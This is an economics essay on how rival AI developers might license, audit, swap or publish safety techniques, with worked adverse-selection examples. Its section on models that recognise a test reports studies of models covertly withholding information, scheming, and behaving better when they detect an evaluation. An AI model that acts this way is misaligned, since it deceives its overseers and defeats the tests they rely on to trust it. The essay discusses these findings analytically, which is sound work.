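# Joint ventures and consortia for pooling AI safety research between competing developers

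## What AI developers could share, and why its value is hard to check beforehand

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and each does its own research on preventing them from causing harm. This research produces safety techniques, which are methods, tools, data sets and practices that make an AI system less likely to cause harm or show whether it would. Different companies have different techniques. For example, one may have a good way to train a model not to deceive its users, while another has a good way to detect whether a model deceives them. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning assets with different owners that are worth more used together than apart.

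In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was working on safety with its top competitors, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini), according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three also plan their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would mainly set benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments, which would not by itself transfer techniques between them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

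Companies that want to combine their techniques have five main options. Under a licence, the owner keeps a technique but lets another party use it on stated terms. Publication gives it to everyone for free. A merger brings both owners' techniques into one company. A consortium is a membership body that funds or coordinates shared work, and its members usually hold no tradable equity in it. A joint venture is a separate entity that two or more parent companies own and control.

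All five face the valuation problem, in which a company can seldom judge what a rival's technique is worth until the rival has disclosed it and the company has tried it. How severe the problem is depends on what the companies want to share.

### What each developer might contribute

Threat reports describe attacks and misuse that a company has seen, including the accounts behind them, the wording of harmful requests and the traces that malware leaves. A bill proposed by US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Such reports need not reveal much commercially sensitive information. The American antitrust agencies'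 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, summarised in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, makes a workable distinction between technical information, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and competitively sensitive information, such as prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans.

A test environment is a simulated situation with a scoring rule, used to observe a model's behavior. Misuse classifiers are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Training methods against deception change the main model itself. Interpretability tools analyze the numbers that pass between a model's layers for signs of what the model represents. Security practice covers how a company protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), vets its staff and isolates its test runs.

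The table below rates the six. The entries are judgements from how each asset works, not measurements.

| Asset | Can a rival check the value before disclosure? | How much commercial knowledge leaks with it? | How much does it depend on the owner's own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | Mostly: a short summary lets the rival search its own logs | Little, if customer and product details stay out | Little |
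| Test environments | Mostly: the owner can run them on the rival's model and hand over the scores | Little, though tests of weapons knowledge carry security secrets | Little to moderate |
| Misuse classifiers | Largely: the rival can send trial requests to a copy that the owner hosts | Moderate: the training data show what misuse the owner sees | Moderate: the owner tunes them to its own traffic |
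| Training methods against deception | Poorly: the results come from the owner's model, and a good score has more than one explanation | Much: they show how the owner trains its models | Much, until someone repeats them elsewhere |
| Interpretability tools | Partly: the owner can demonstrate them on a public model | Moderate, and much if data on the owner's model come along | Much for a finished tool, less for the recipe |
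| Security practice | Poorly: success looks like nothing happening | Little about products, but a good deal that would help an intruder | Little on models, much on the owner's systems and staff |

The third column concerns leakage, the unintended passing of commercially valuable knowledge to a partner during cooperation. The closest discussion of leakage in safety research is about rival states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety techniques also make a model perform better. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The paper also warns that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities can involve sensitive security information, and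 that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. Sharing techniques that improve performance is probably a greater concern between companies than between governments, because the partner sells a competing product and can bring the improvement to market.

### Paying for something unseen

The valuation problem is much older than the AI industry. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that competitive markets would not produce and spread the right amount of knowledge, partly because of the disclosure paradox. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. The seller must therefore either give the information away or ask the buyer to pay for something he cannot evaluate.

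Showing information to a buyer would be safe if the owner could stop the buyer from using it. Arrow thought the law could offer only partial protection, because using information productively tends to reveal it, nobody can define one item sharply enough to separate it from related information, and staff who change employers take knowledge with them. The last point has some force in AI, where a few companies compete for the same researchers. There is evidence that the paradox stops real deals. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 study by Dushnitsky and Shaver of 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, which found that many relationships never form because the entrepreneur may fear imitation.

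Stiglitz (2000) notes in *The Contributions of the Economics of Information to Twentieth Century Economics* that customers can inspect a chair before deciding whether to buy it, which they can't do with information. Repeat purchases don't help buyers judge information as they do with groceries, because each new piece has to differ from the last. Stiglitz concludes that buyers have to rely heavily on the seller's reputation. Three or four developers who expect to deal with one another for years could build such reputations, but only if failures are discovered, and a weak safety technique may go unnoticed for a long time.

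Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot yet check a piece of information goes by the average value of that class of information in past experience. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to explain how paying the average affects sellers. The owner of a car knows whether it is sound but the buyer does not, so sound cars and bad ones sell for the same price. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on offer and so lowers the price again.

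In his numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only cars of quality below *p* are for sale. Their average quality is *p*/2, so buyers value them at three quarters of *p* on average, and no car sells at any price. Insurers call this adverse selection. Owners of good assets withdraw because buyers can't tell good from bad and offer only an average price.

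### A worked example

Suppose one developer has a safety technique that a rival could use. The technique is equally likely to be good or poor, and only the owner knows which.

| | Good technique | Poor technique |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Worth to the rival | 100 | 20 |
| Cost to the owner of disclosing it | 70 | 10 |
| Net gain if it changes hands | 30 | 10 |

A developer that shares a technique gives up the lead that technique gives it and may leak other information in the process, though it may also benefit from having a safer competitor. It has more to lose by sharing a good technique, because a good technique gives it a larger lead.

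If the rival has to agree on a single payment before it sees the technique, it will offer at most the average value, ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60. The owner of a good technique needs at least 70 and declines, while the owner of a poor one accepts. A rival who paid 60 would therefore receive only poor techniques, worth 20, and lose 40 each time. Once it realizes this, it offers 20 or less, and only poor techniques are sold. Trade with full knowledge would create an average gain of 20 per technique (half of 30 plus half of 10), but blind trade creates only 5 because the gain of 30 on each good technique is lost.

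The deal also fails if the owner of a good technique discloses it first in the hope of payment. The owner loses 70, the rival gains 100, and the rival then has no reason to pay.

The outcome is sensitive to what the rival knows, but the rival can tolerate considerable doubt. If the probability of a good technique were *q*, the rival would pay up to 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*). This reaches 70, enough for a developer to trade a good technique, when *q* is 0.625. An imperfect test could have the same effect at even odds. Suppose every good technique passes the test, along with a share *r* of the poor ones. The proportion of good techniques among those that pass is then 1/(1 + *r*), which reaches 0.625 when *r* is 0.6. The trade can therefore still happen if the test wrongly passes as many as six in ten poor techniques.

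Stephenson and colleagues have proposed a way to run such a test without disclosure, using a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the people who operate the machine. The buyer and seller each send in an AI agent. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which appraises it, and the two bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes everything. In their model the parties split the gain equally, so in the example above the good technique would sell for 85 and the poor one for 15.

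This is still theoretical. It comes from a paper whose lead author works at the investment firm Pantera Capital, and according to the paper, such hardware is only safe for secrets below a certain value. The approach also depends on the buyer's agent being able to appraise the invention accurately enough. John Harrison's marine chronometer, the paper's opening example, would have met that condition because a test at sea would show whether it kept time, but many safety techniques are much harder to judge.

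### Why safety techniques are hard to test

Part of any training technique is know-how that its owners use but do not write down, such as which data to throw out, how to tell when a training run has gone wrong, and what to try next. A rival that follows the written description and sees no benefit cannot tell whether the technique is poor or it applied the technique badly.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that it is hard to judge a research idea's worth from a written description. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, collected 30 proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers for reducing specific faults in small language models, such as deception or flattery of the user. They implemented each proposal faithfully and scored it on the benchmarks it was meant to improve. For three of the seven kinds of fault covered,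 no proposal both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The 28 researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, so the results are a harsh measure of their skill. But a rival developer is in roughly the same position when it must decide what an idea is worth after reading only a summary.

A technique that worked on its owner's model may do little for a model with different training data and a different history, and may even damage it. For example, consistency training is a published method for reducing flattery and resisting prompts that trick a model into misbehaving, but it can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has, according to work by Africa and Mani (2026) cited by Chen and colleagues. The best methods in Chen and colleagues' own study kept their benefit when they re-ran them on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but the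 original models were small (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters), and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial developer would want to know.

Sellers in Akerlof's car market know more than buyers about the cars, but the owner of a safety technique shares the rival's doubt about whether it will carry over. The owner has never seen the inside of the rival's model and cannot know how the technique will fare there. Adverse selection requires one party to know more than the other, so this shared doubt is an ordinary risk and need not prevent a deal. Suppose that in the worked example neither side knew whether the technique was good. The owner's expected cost of disclosure would be ½ × 70 + ½ × 10 = 40, and the rival would still pay up to 60, so they could strike a deal.

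Measuring rare harms takes a lot of testing, whoever does it. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations will miss it about nine times in ten, with or without the safety technique being tested. Developers would need several million conversations to tell with any confidence that the technique had halved the rate. Chen and colleagues raise a related difficulty with agents that work unsupervised for days. Some failures may appear only in runs that long, and observing them reliably could take many such runs. A rival deciding whether to buy a technique will not do this much testing, and the owner may not have either.

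Finally, an owner reports only some of its scores. Chen and colleagues had counted their attempts, so they could say that each of their best results was the best of about 150 scored attempts and therefore biased upwards. A rival who hears of one impressive score does not know how many attempts it was chosen from.

### Models that recognise a test

The most awkward obstacle is that a model may behave better because it has detected a test. The standard demonstration comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI describes the study in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (17 September 2025).

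The researchers studied scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Since nobody can observe this directly, they counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against covert action and reason about them before acting. For the evaluation, they used 26 test suites with more than 180 environments in total, which different researchers had built by different methods so that the tests would not resemble the training.

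Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. On a separate OpenAI test using conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable and says it does not fully understand why the second drop was so much smaller.

One possible explanation is that the models recognised they were being tested. In their written reasoning, they sometimes remark that the situation looks like a test. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these remarks and less frequent when they added them. The models also recognised tests more often after the training against scheming than before it, and ordinary capability training had the same effect. OpenAI concludes that the growth in test recognition "could explain some of the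 reduction", but does not claim to know how much.

This is close to the worst case for a rival that has to name a price. As OpenAI itself stresses, training that removes deception and training that teaches a model to hide it under observation give the same scores. In the worked example, a poor technique of this sort would pass the test nearly as often as a good one, so the share *r* would be close to 1, well above the 0.6 at which the trade breaks down.

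Later findings are less clear-cut. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models tested, a simple statistical probe on internal activity could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model may represent this difference without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. The same paper records that an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The size of the effect probably varies by model and test, so a buyer would have to measure it again for each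 technique.

Measuring it takes access that rivals do not normally grant each other. Apollo's method required the models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI let Apollo see at a limited rate for the length of the project. The two teams also shared their training and test data. Apollo does not sell a competing model, but a company that does could learn a great deal from such reasoning, including how to train its own model to reason in the same way. Other remedies require even more access. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently under test and then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during a test as it did with real users, which requires access to the model itself.

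### Does cheap reinvention make secrets worthless?

The argument so far depends on the rival having to get the technique from its owner. If the rival could find an equivalent on its own in a few days, the secret would be worth little and the valuation problem would hardly matter. Chen and colleagues' study is directly relevant because its main purpose was to test how well AI systems can do such research unaided.

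Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the work. For each of ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed and wrote up a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agent then posted its findings for the others to build on. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

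The best methods reduced all ten faults, both on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve and on one hidden from them. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, because the humans could not revise their proposals. Still, the agents were strikingly inexpensive at about $4 an hour each, or less than $1,000 for five agents over the full 48 hours, excluding the cost of the training hardware.

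The team also ran a test closer to a commercial setting, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only the initial part of its safety training. After about 60 hours of automated work, using some 2,400 training examples, the corrected model scored 65% for alignment on these ten faults, close to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training.

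When a technique is this cheap to reinvent, two of the figures in the worked example fall. The rival will not pay more for the technique than it would cost to find again, and the owner loses less by disclosing it, because its lead would have lasted only as long as the rival's search. A trade would therefore bring less benefit, but the owner would also have less reason to refuse it. For faults like these, there seems to be little reason to set up a jointly owned company.

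But the agents needed others to supply good benchmarks and published research. They needed three to five benchmarks for each fault, and when the researchers let them work against only one, the result did not generalise. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and in a single trial without the literature survey, they removed 20.7% of the fault, down from 29.4%. If methods become easy to find, test environments and open publication will become more valuable.

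Techniques are also harder to reinvent for the faults that worry safety researchers most. Chen and colleagues write that an agent has nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark, because it is new or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research (research on making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) consists of loosely defined tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated research on such tasks could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither humans nor other agents detect, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe. A rival that reinvented a technique for one of these tasks would not know whether it had succeeded, so secret techniques keep their value, but that value is hard to judge for the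 same reason.

### Assets without a valuation problem

Developers can avoid this problem when the rival is able to check the asset or when disclosing it costs the owner little. In the worked example, the rival would pay up to 60 without knowing whether the technique is good, so an owner would still sell a good technique if disclosing it cost less than 60.

Threat reports avoid the valuation problem because the recipient can search its own records for the pattern described, and the sender loses almost nothing by sharing a report once it has removed customer details. Test environments mostly avoid it too, because a company can run its tests on a rival's model and report the results without handing over the tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with each other's models. Tests that contain dangerous knowledge are the exception. A rival can try a misuse classifier through a hosted copy, but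 the owner has to limit the number of requests, since a rival with unlimited use could train an imitation on the classifier's answers. Training methods for correcting well-measured faults also avoid the problem, because a neutral evaluator can measure how well they work on the rival's own model, and the rival could probably rediscover them anyway.

Rivals far more hostile than competing AI developers have shared simple safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both sides recognised the benefit and the device was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. They expect shared protocols and ways of verifying what an AI developer is doing to be the most suitable areas for rival states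 to cooperate on AI safety.

The valuation problem remains in full for security practices and for methods of training the most capable models not to deceive. Those models can recognize tests, which undermines the evidence that the training works. The value of interpretability tools can be partly checked beforehand. An owner can demonstrate a tool on a public model, but a rival can learn whether it works on its own model only by adapting it to that model, with the owner's help and at the owner's risk.

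## Licensing safety techniques

Developers can license a technique to a rival without setting up a new company or giving up control of their research. In most licences, the two sides first sign a confidentiality agreement, and the owner discloses a little about the technique. They then agree on a fee or royalty and on what the licensee may do with the technique. Someone checks that both sides keep to the terms until the licence ends. The valuation problem affects each of these steps.

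### From confidentiality agreement to termination

In theory, a confidentiality agreement removes Arrow's paradox by giving the owner the right to sue if the rival uses what it has seen without paying. But Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, point out that unauthorised use is hard to prove, because a court has to establish who knew what, when they knew it, and whether they used it. Buyers are also wary, because one that looks at an idea, turns it down and later launches something similar may face an expensive lawsuit even if it did the work itself. The paper cites a survey of 243 corporations, nearly half of which refused to examine an unsolicited idea unless the inventor first waived confidentiality.

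AI developers have more reason than most to worry about being accused of copying, since they all work on the same problems. Chen and colleagues' agents found good methods for well-measured faults within hours. A developer that had seen a rival's method would struggle to prove that it found its own independently, so its lawyers may prefer that it never look.

In Anton and Yao's model, the owner of a strong idea may waive its right to sue in order to attract more bidders. Owners of weak ideas then do the same, because insisting on confidentiality would reveal that their ideas are weak. The buyer therefore can't judge an idea's quality from the waiver, and the owner of the strong idea has to disclose more to show that it is strong.

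Limited disclosure usually means a summary, some scores or a demonstration on a public model. This is enough to assess a misuse classifier but not a method of training against deception. To show that its model had not merely learned to recognise tests, the method's owner would have to disclose most of what it wanted to sell.

The form of payment determines who bears the risk that a licensed technique works poorly. A lump sum agreed in advance puts all of that risk on the licensee, which leads to adverse selection because owners of poor techniques have the most reason to sell on those terms. A royalty rises with the licensee's use or success, so the owner of a poor technique can expect little from it. But a royalty has to be based on something measurable, and the benefit of a safety technique is harm that doesn't happen. The licensee also does the measuring, and it pays less if it reports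 that the technique achieved little. Its public statements are a partial check, since a developer that advertises its new model as unusually honest can't easily tell the licensor that the honesty training failed, although it can credit its own methods for the result.

The license might allow the licensee to make its models safer but not more capable. Some techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, do both in the same training run, and no inspector could separate the two effects afterwards. An owner that expects this will also charge for the commercial benefit, which is even harder to estimate in advance.

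Threatening to terminate a licence for a safety technique is a weak threat. A manufacturer that loses a patent licence has to stop making the product, but a developer whose licence ends still has staff who remember the method and a model already trained with it. The owner can do little more than withhold updates and help, unless the contract requires the licensee to withdraw the model.

Lewis and Schwartz (2015), in *Pay for Play*, suggest a way to make quitting more costly. In their model, two drug companies share a factory and must disclose private information about their products to each other. Before each disclosure, both pay a deposit, and a company that quits forfeits its deposit to the other. Such deposits would also suit a licence that runs over several exchanges, because a court can easily tell whether a company has quit but not whether a technique was any good.

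### A fee that depends on an audit

The obvious remedy is for the rival to pay only if an independent auditor finds that the technique works. In the worked example, a technique is equally likely to be good (worth 100 to the rival, at a cost of 70 to the owner) or poor (worth 20, at a cost of 10). The owner hands the technique over, the auditor tests it on the rival's model, and the rival pays a fee *F* only if the technique passes. The rival keeps the technique either way.

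Let *g* be the probability that a good technique passes and *b* the probability that a poor one does. The owner of a good technique receives *gF* on average and gives up 70, so it needs a fee of at least 70/*g*. At that fee, the owner of a poor technique receives 70*b*/*g* on average. The rival cannot tell the two apart, so its average payment is

½ × 70 + ½ × 70*b*/*g* = 35(1 + *b*/*g*).

The average technique is worth 60 to the rival, so it breaks even only if 35(1 + *b*/*g*) is at most 60, that is, if *b*/*g* is at most 5/7 (about 0.71).

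| Pass rates, good / poor | *b*/*g* | Lowest fee the owner of a good technique accepts | Rival's average payment | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.22 | 77.8 | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.57 | 100 | 55 | 5 |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.83 | 116.7 | 64.2 | −4.2 |

The deal still goes through even though the audit, with rates of 0.7 and 0.4, is fairly bad. The fee of 100 equals the full value of a good technique to the rival, but the rival pays nothing for a technique that fails the audit and can still use it. This is also why the limit here is 5/7 rather than the earlier 0.6, which applied when the rival rejected every technique that failed its test.

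Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. A harsh audit that passed one good technique in ten and one poor technique in twenty would satisfy the condition, at a fee of 700. Real companies would balk at those terms because they care about the size of a possible loss as well as the average outcome.

The audit with pass rates of 0.6 for good techniques and 0.5 for poor ones does not work when only the rival pays, but it can work if the owner also pays when its technique fails. Suppose the rival pays the owner 150 for a pass and the owner pays the rival 50 for a failure. The owner of a good technique then receives 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 50 = 70 on average, which just covers its cost. The owner of a poor technique receives 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50 on average. The rival's average payment across both types is therefore 60, and the rival breaks even.

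The penalty has to grow quickly as the two pass rates converge. With rates of 0.6 and 0.58, it would have to be at least 530. Training that teaches a model to recognise tests could bring the rates about that close, and if they are equal, no penalty is large enough.

These figures assume an honest auditor. If the licensee runs the tests itself, it can hide some of the passes. If it hides one in four, the chance that the owner of a good technique gets paid under the best of the three audits falls from 0.9 to 0.675, and the lowest fee the owner will accept rises from 78 to 104. The ratio *b*/*g* stays the same, so an owner that foresees the cheating can charge more. But a higher fee makes hiding a pass more profitable, so the owner can't be sure the licensee will stop at one in four. An auditor who reports to both sides at once prevents the licensee from hiding passes. An owner that learns the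 auditor's benchmarks can cheat too, by tuning its technique to them, which raises *b*.

### Patents and trade secrets

Developers have little reason to patent most safety techniques, although a patent would in principle solve the valuation problem by letting the owner show a rival the whole technique and still stop the rival from using it. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, so every competitor could read the method. The owner would then struggle to detect unauthorized use, because a training method leaves no obvious mark on a model that customers reach only over the internet. Suing a competitor for making its model safer would also be hard to justify publicly.

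*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models an innovator whose patent gives only limited protection and helps imitators. In the model, the innovator keeps its most valuable inventions secret when protection is weak. If this holds for AI, the safety techniques that developers patent will tend to be minor ones.

Trade-secret law covers more, and the owner doesn't have to publish anything. Anton and Yao, citing a legal handbook, define a trade secret as any useful business information that gives an advantage over competitors who lack it. This includes methods, processes and knowledge of what does not work. A safety team's failed experiments may be among its most useful knowledge, because learning about them would save a rival months of work, and the team has probably never written them up.

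A licence can add to this protection by naming the staff who may read the material, barring them from competing projects for a time, and banning any transfer to third parties. It can also require the licensee to record its own related work before it sees the material, which makes later disputes about independent discovery easier to settle. But trade-secret law does not stop a rival from using a method it discovers independently, and protection ends once the secret is public.

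### Selling an idea without legal protection

Two models by the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao show how a seller might get paid even if the law gave it no protection. In Anton and Yao (1994), *Expropriation and Inventions*, an inventor with little money has an easily copied invention that two competing companies could use. The inventor shows it to one of them for free. This company now knows what the invention is worth and could use it without paying. But the inventor can tell the competitor, which would end the company's exclusive use, so the company pays the inventor to keep quiet.

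The inventor's threat to deal with a competitor has to be credible. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) explains that this credibility comes from the inventor's own interest rather than spite. If the company offers less than roughly what a firm would earn when both firms have the invention, the inventor does better by dealing with the competitor. Even an inventor with almost no wealth can therefore capture a significant part of the invention's value.

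An AI developer would find this threat hard to use because, unlike an independent inventor, it sells a competing product. Telling a second rival about the technique would further reduce its own lead. The threatened company would also have less to lose, since the developer would be using the technique anyway. That company might even be glad for a competitor to have the technique, if it fears that an accident elsewhere would bring new regulation on the whole industry.

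*The Sale of Ideas*, by Anton and Yao (2002), has the seller disclose only part of the idea. Two companies are trying to develop the same product, which earns a prize Π only if one of them succeeds alone. Each has a chance α of success by itself, and the full idea would raise that chance to θ. The seller, who alone knows θ, gives both companies part of the idea for free. They then bid for the rest, offering contracts that pay the seller if the product earns the prize and charge it a penalty otherwise. The penalty can't exceed the seller's bond *L*, the amount it is able to put at risk. In equilibrium the free part raises each company's chance of success to

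φ = *L*/Π + (1 − *L*/(αΠ))θ,

and the seller earns *L*(θ − α)/α on average.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the idea raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, adding 30 in value. A seller with no bond gives away the whole idea and earns nothing. A seller with a bond of 10 has to give away enough of the idea to raise the chance to 0.625, which is three quarters of the improvement, and earns 7.5. With a bond of 20 it gives away half and earns 15, and with a bond of 40 it discloses nothing useful and earns the full 30.

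The part disclosed for free is convincing because a seller cannot disclose knowledge it doesn't have. The bond deters sellers who have already disclosed everything from pretending to have more, because they would pay the penalty too often for the bluff to be worthwhile.

Unlike the inventor, large AI developers could easily afford to post a bond, but they lack a verifiable outcome. A court can check whether a product made a profit, but a fall in rare deceptive behaviour doesn't show up in any company's accounts. An audit result would have to take the place of profit, so the limits on audits apply here too.

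Anton and Yao (2005) add that a seller with one protected and one unprotected piece of knowledge earns more by selling the protected piece first than by selling both together. The seller can use the proceeds to post a larger bond when it sells the unprotected piece, which would help a small safety start-up more than Google.

The buyer also worries that the owner will sell the same secret to someone else. *Knowledge Disclosure, Patents, and Optimal Organization of Research and Development* compares selling an early-stage result openly under a patent with selling it secretly to one company. For the result to stay secret, the seller needs a share of the buyer's later revenue, so that it would lose money by telling a competitor. In the paper's model, more valuable knowledge is more likely to be sold this way. Between AI developers, this arrangement would give one company a financial interest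 in a direct competitor's sales, which is a step towards joint ownership.

### Swapping techniques

Under a cross-licence, two companies license techniques to each other, often for little or no money. This has the same problem as a sale, though it looks fairer. Suppose two developers each own a technique from the worked example, and each knows the quality of its own technique but not the other's. The owner of a good technique would give up 70 and receive something worth 60 on average, so it declines. The owner of a poor technique would give up only 10, so it accepts. As a result, developers only swap poor techniques for other poor ones, and each side gains 10.

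Complementary assets can change this. If a good technique were worth 120 to a developer that already had a good one of its own, the average value of what it received would be ½ × 120 + ½ × 20 = 70. The developer would then just break even, and developers could trade every technique.

The companies can also agree, before they do the research, that each will share whatever it finds. At that point neither knows whether its technique will be good, and each expects to give up 40 and receive 60, so both want to sign. But a developer that later finds a good technique is tempted to withhold it and share a poor one, giving up 10 instead of 70.

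*Research joint ventures vs. cross licensing agreements* (Pastor and Sandonis, 2002) compares the two arrangements in a model where research may fail and the partners have private information. The joint venture gives better incentives, exploits synergies and spreads the partners' know-how more widely. But its partners may withhold know-how that the venture needs, a risk absent from the model's cross-licence, so cross-licensing is sometimes the better choice. In a separate model co-written by the economist Lahmandi-Ayed, cross-licensing may also be better for society than a joint venture whose members coordinate their research as a cartel would.

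This advantage of cross-licensing is probably smaller for safety techniques than in the model. It is strongest when a partner can tell on delivery that a result is complete, as with a working chemical process. If a training method works only with its owner's unwritten know-how, the method alone is not a complete result, and the owner can withhold the know-how as easily under a cross-licence as in a joint venture.

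### The licence between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-documented licence between large AI companies is Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. The two are partners that also compete, and Microsoft owned about 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Because the licence covers models and general research methods, it is only an indirect guide to how a licence for safety techniques would fare between companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies need not announce licences for safety techniques, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that none exist.

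For years, Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft would have lost access to the technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature announcement. This is the reverse of the under-reporting problem, because OpenAI stood to gain from reaching AGI and was also the one to certify it.

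In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft gave an independent panel of experts the decision on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). Windows Central reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The research category did not include model weights, architecture or fine-tuning code, which Microsoft could use under separate terms, according to PPC Land.

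The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, and the terms on OpenAI's page (2026) no longer depend on AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, now up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. The agreement was still in force in late October 2026, when Infobae reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, a figure neither company has confirmed.

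The change had other causes too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Still, a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Both companies had good lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. They tried relying on one party's judgement and then on an expert panel, before settling on calendar dates and a share of revenue. A fee that depends on whether a safety technique works would need the kind of judgement they abandoned, although an auditor with agreed benchmarks has an easier job than a panel that must decide whether a system is AGI.

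OpenAI also told the newspaper that it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research methods, except where Microsoft needs them to sell products. Microsoft kept its access to finished models, which it can test, but is losing most of its access to new methods, the part of the licence closest to a safety technique. OpenAI's wish for independence may explain this just as well as any difficulty in valuing the methods. Either way, OpenAI was able to negotiate an end to most of this sharing, even though Microsoft was its largest shareholder.

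## Publishing safety research openly

A developer that publishes a technique doesn't have to agree a price with anyone. Any rival can read the paper, download the code, try it on its own model and drop it if it does nothing. Testing a poor technique uses up some of the rival's staff time and computing, whereas a rival that paid 60 for one in the worked example lost 40. Arrow thought that information, once it exists, should ideally be free apart from the cost of passing it on. But a developer still needs some reason to do the research and give it away.

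### What the author gains and gives up

Publishing safety research can earn a developer a reputation for care, attract researchers who want to publish, and give it influence over how the industry tests models. It also makes accidents at other companies less likely, and those accidents could lead to regulation of every developer.

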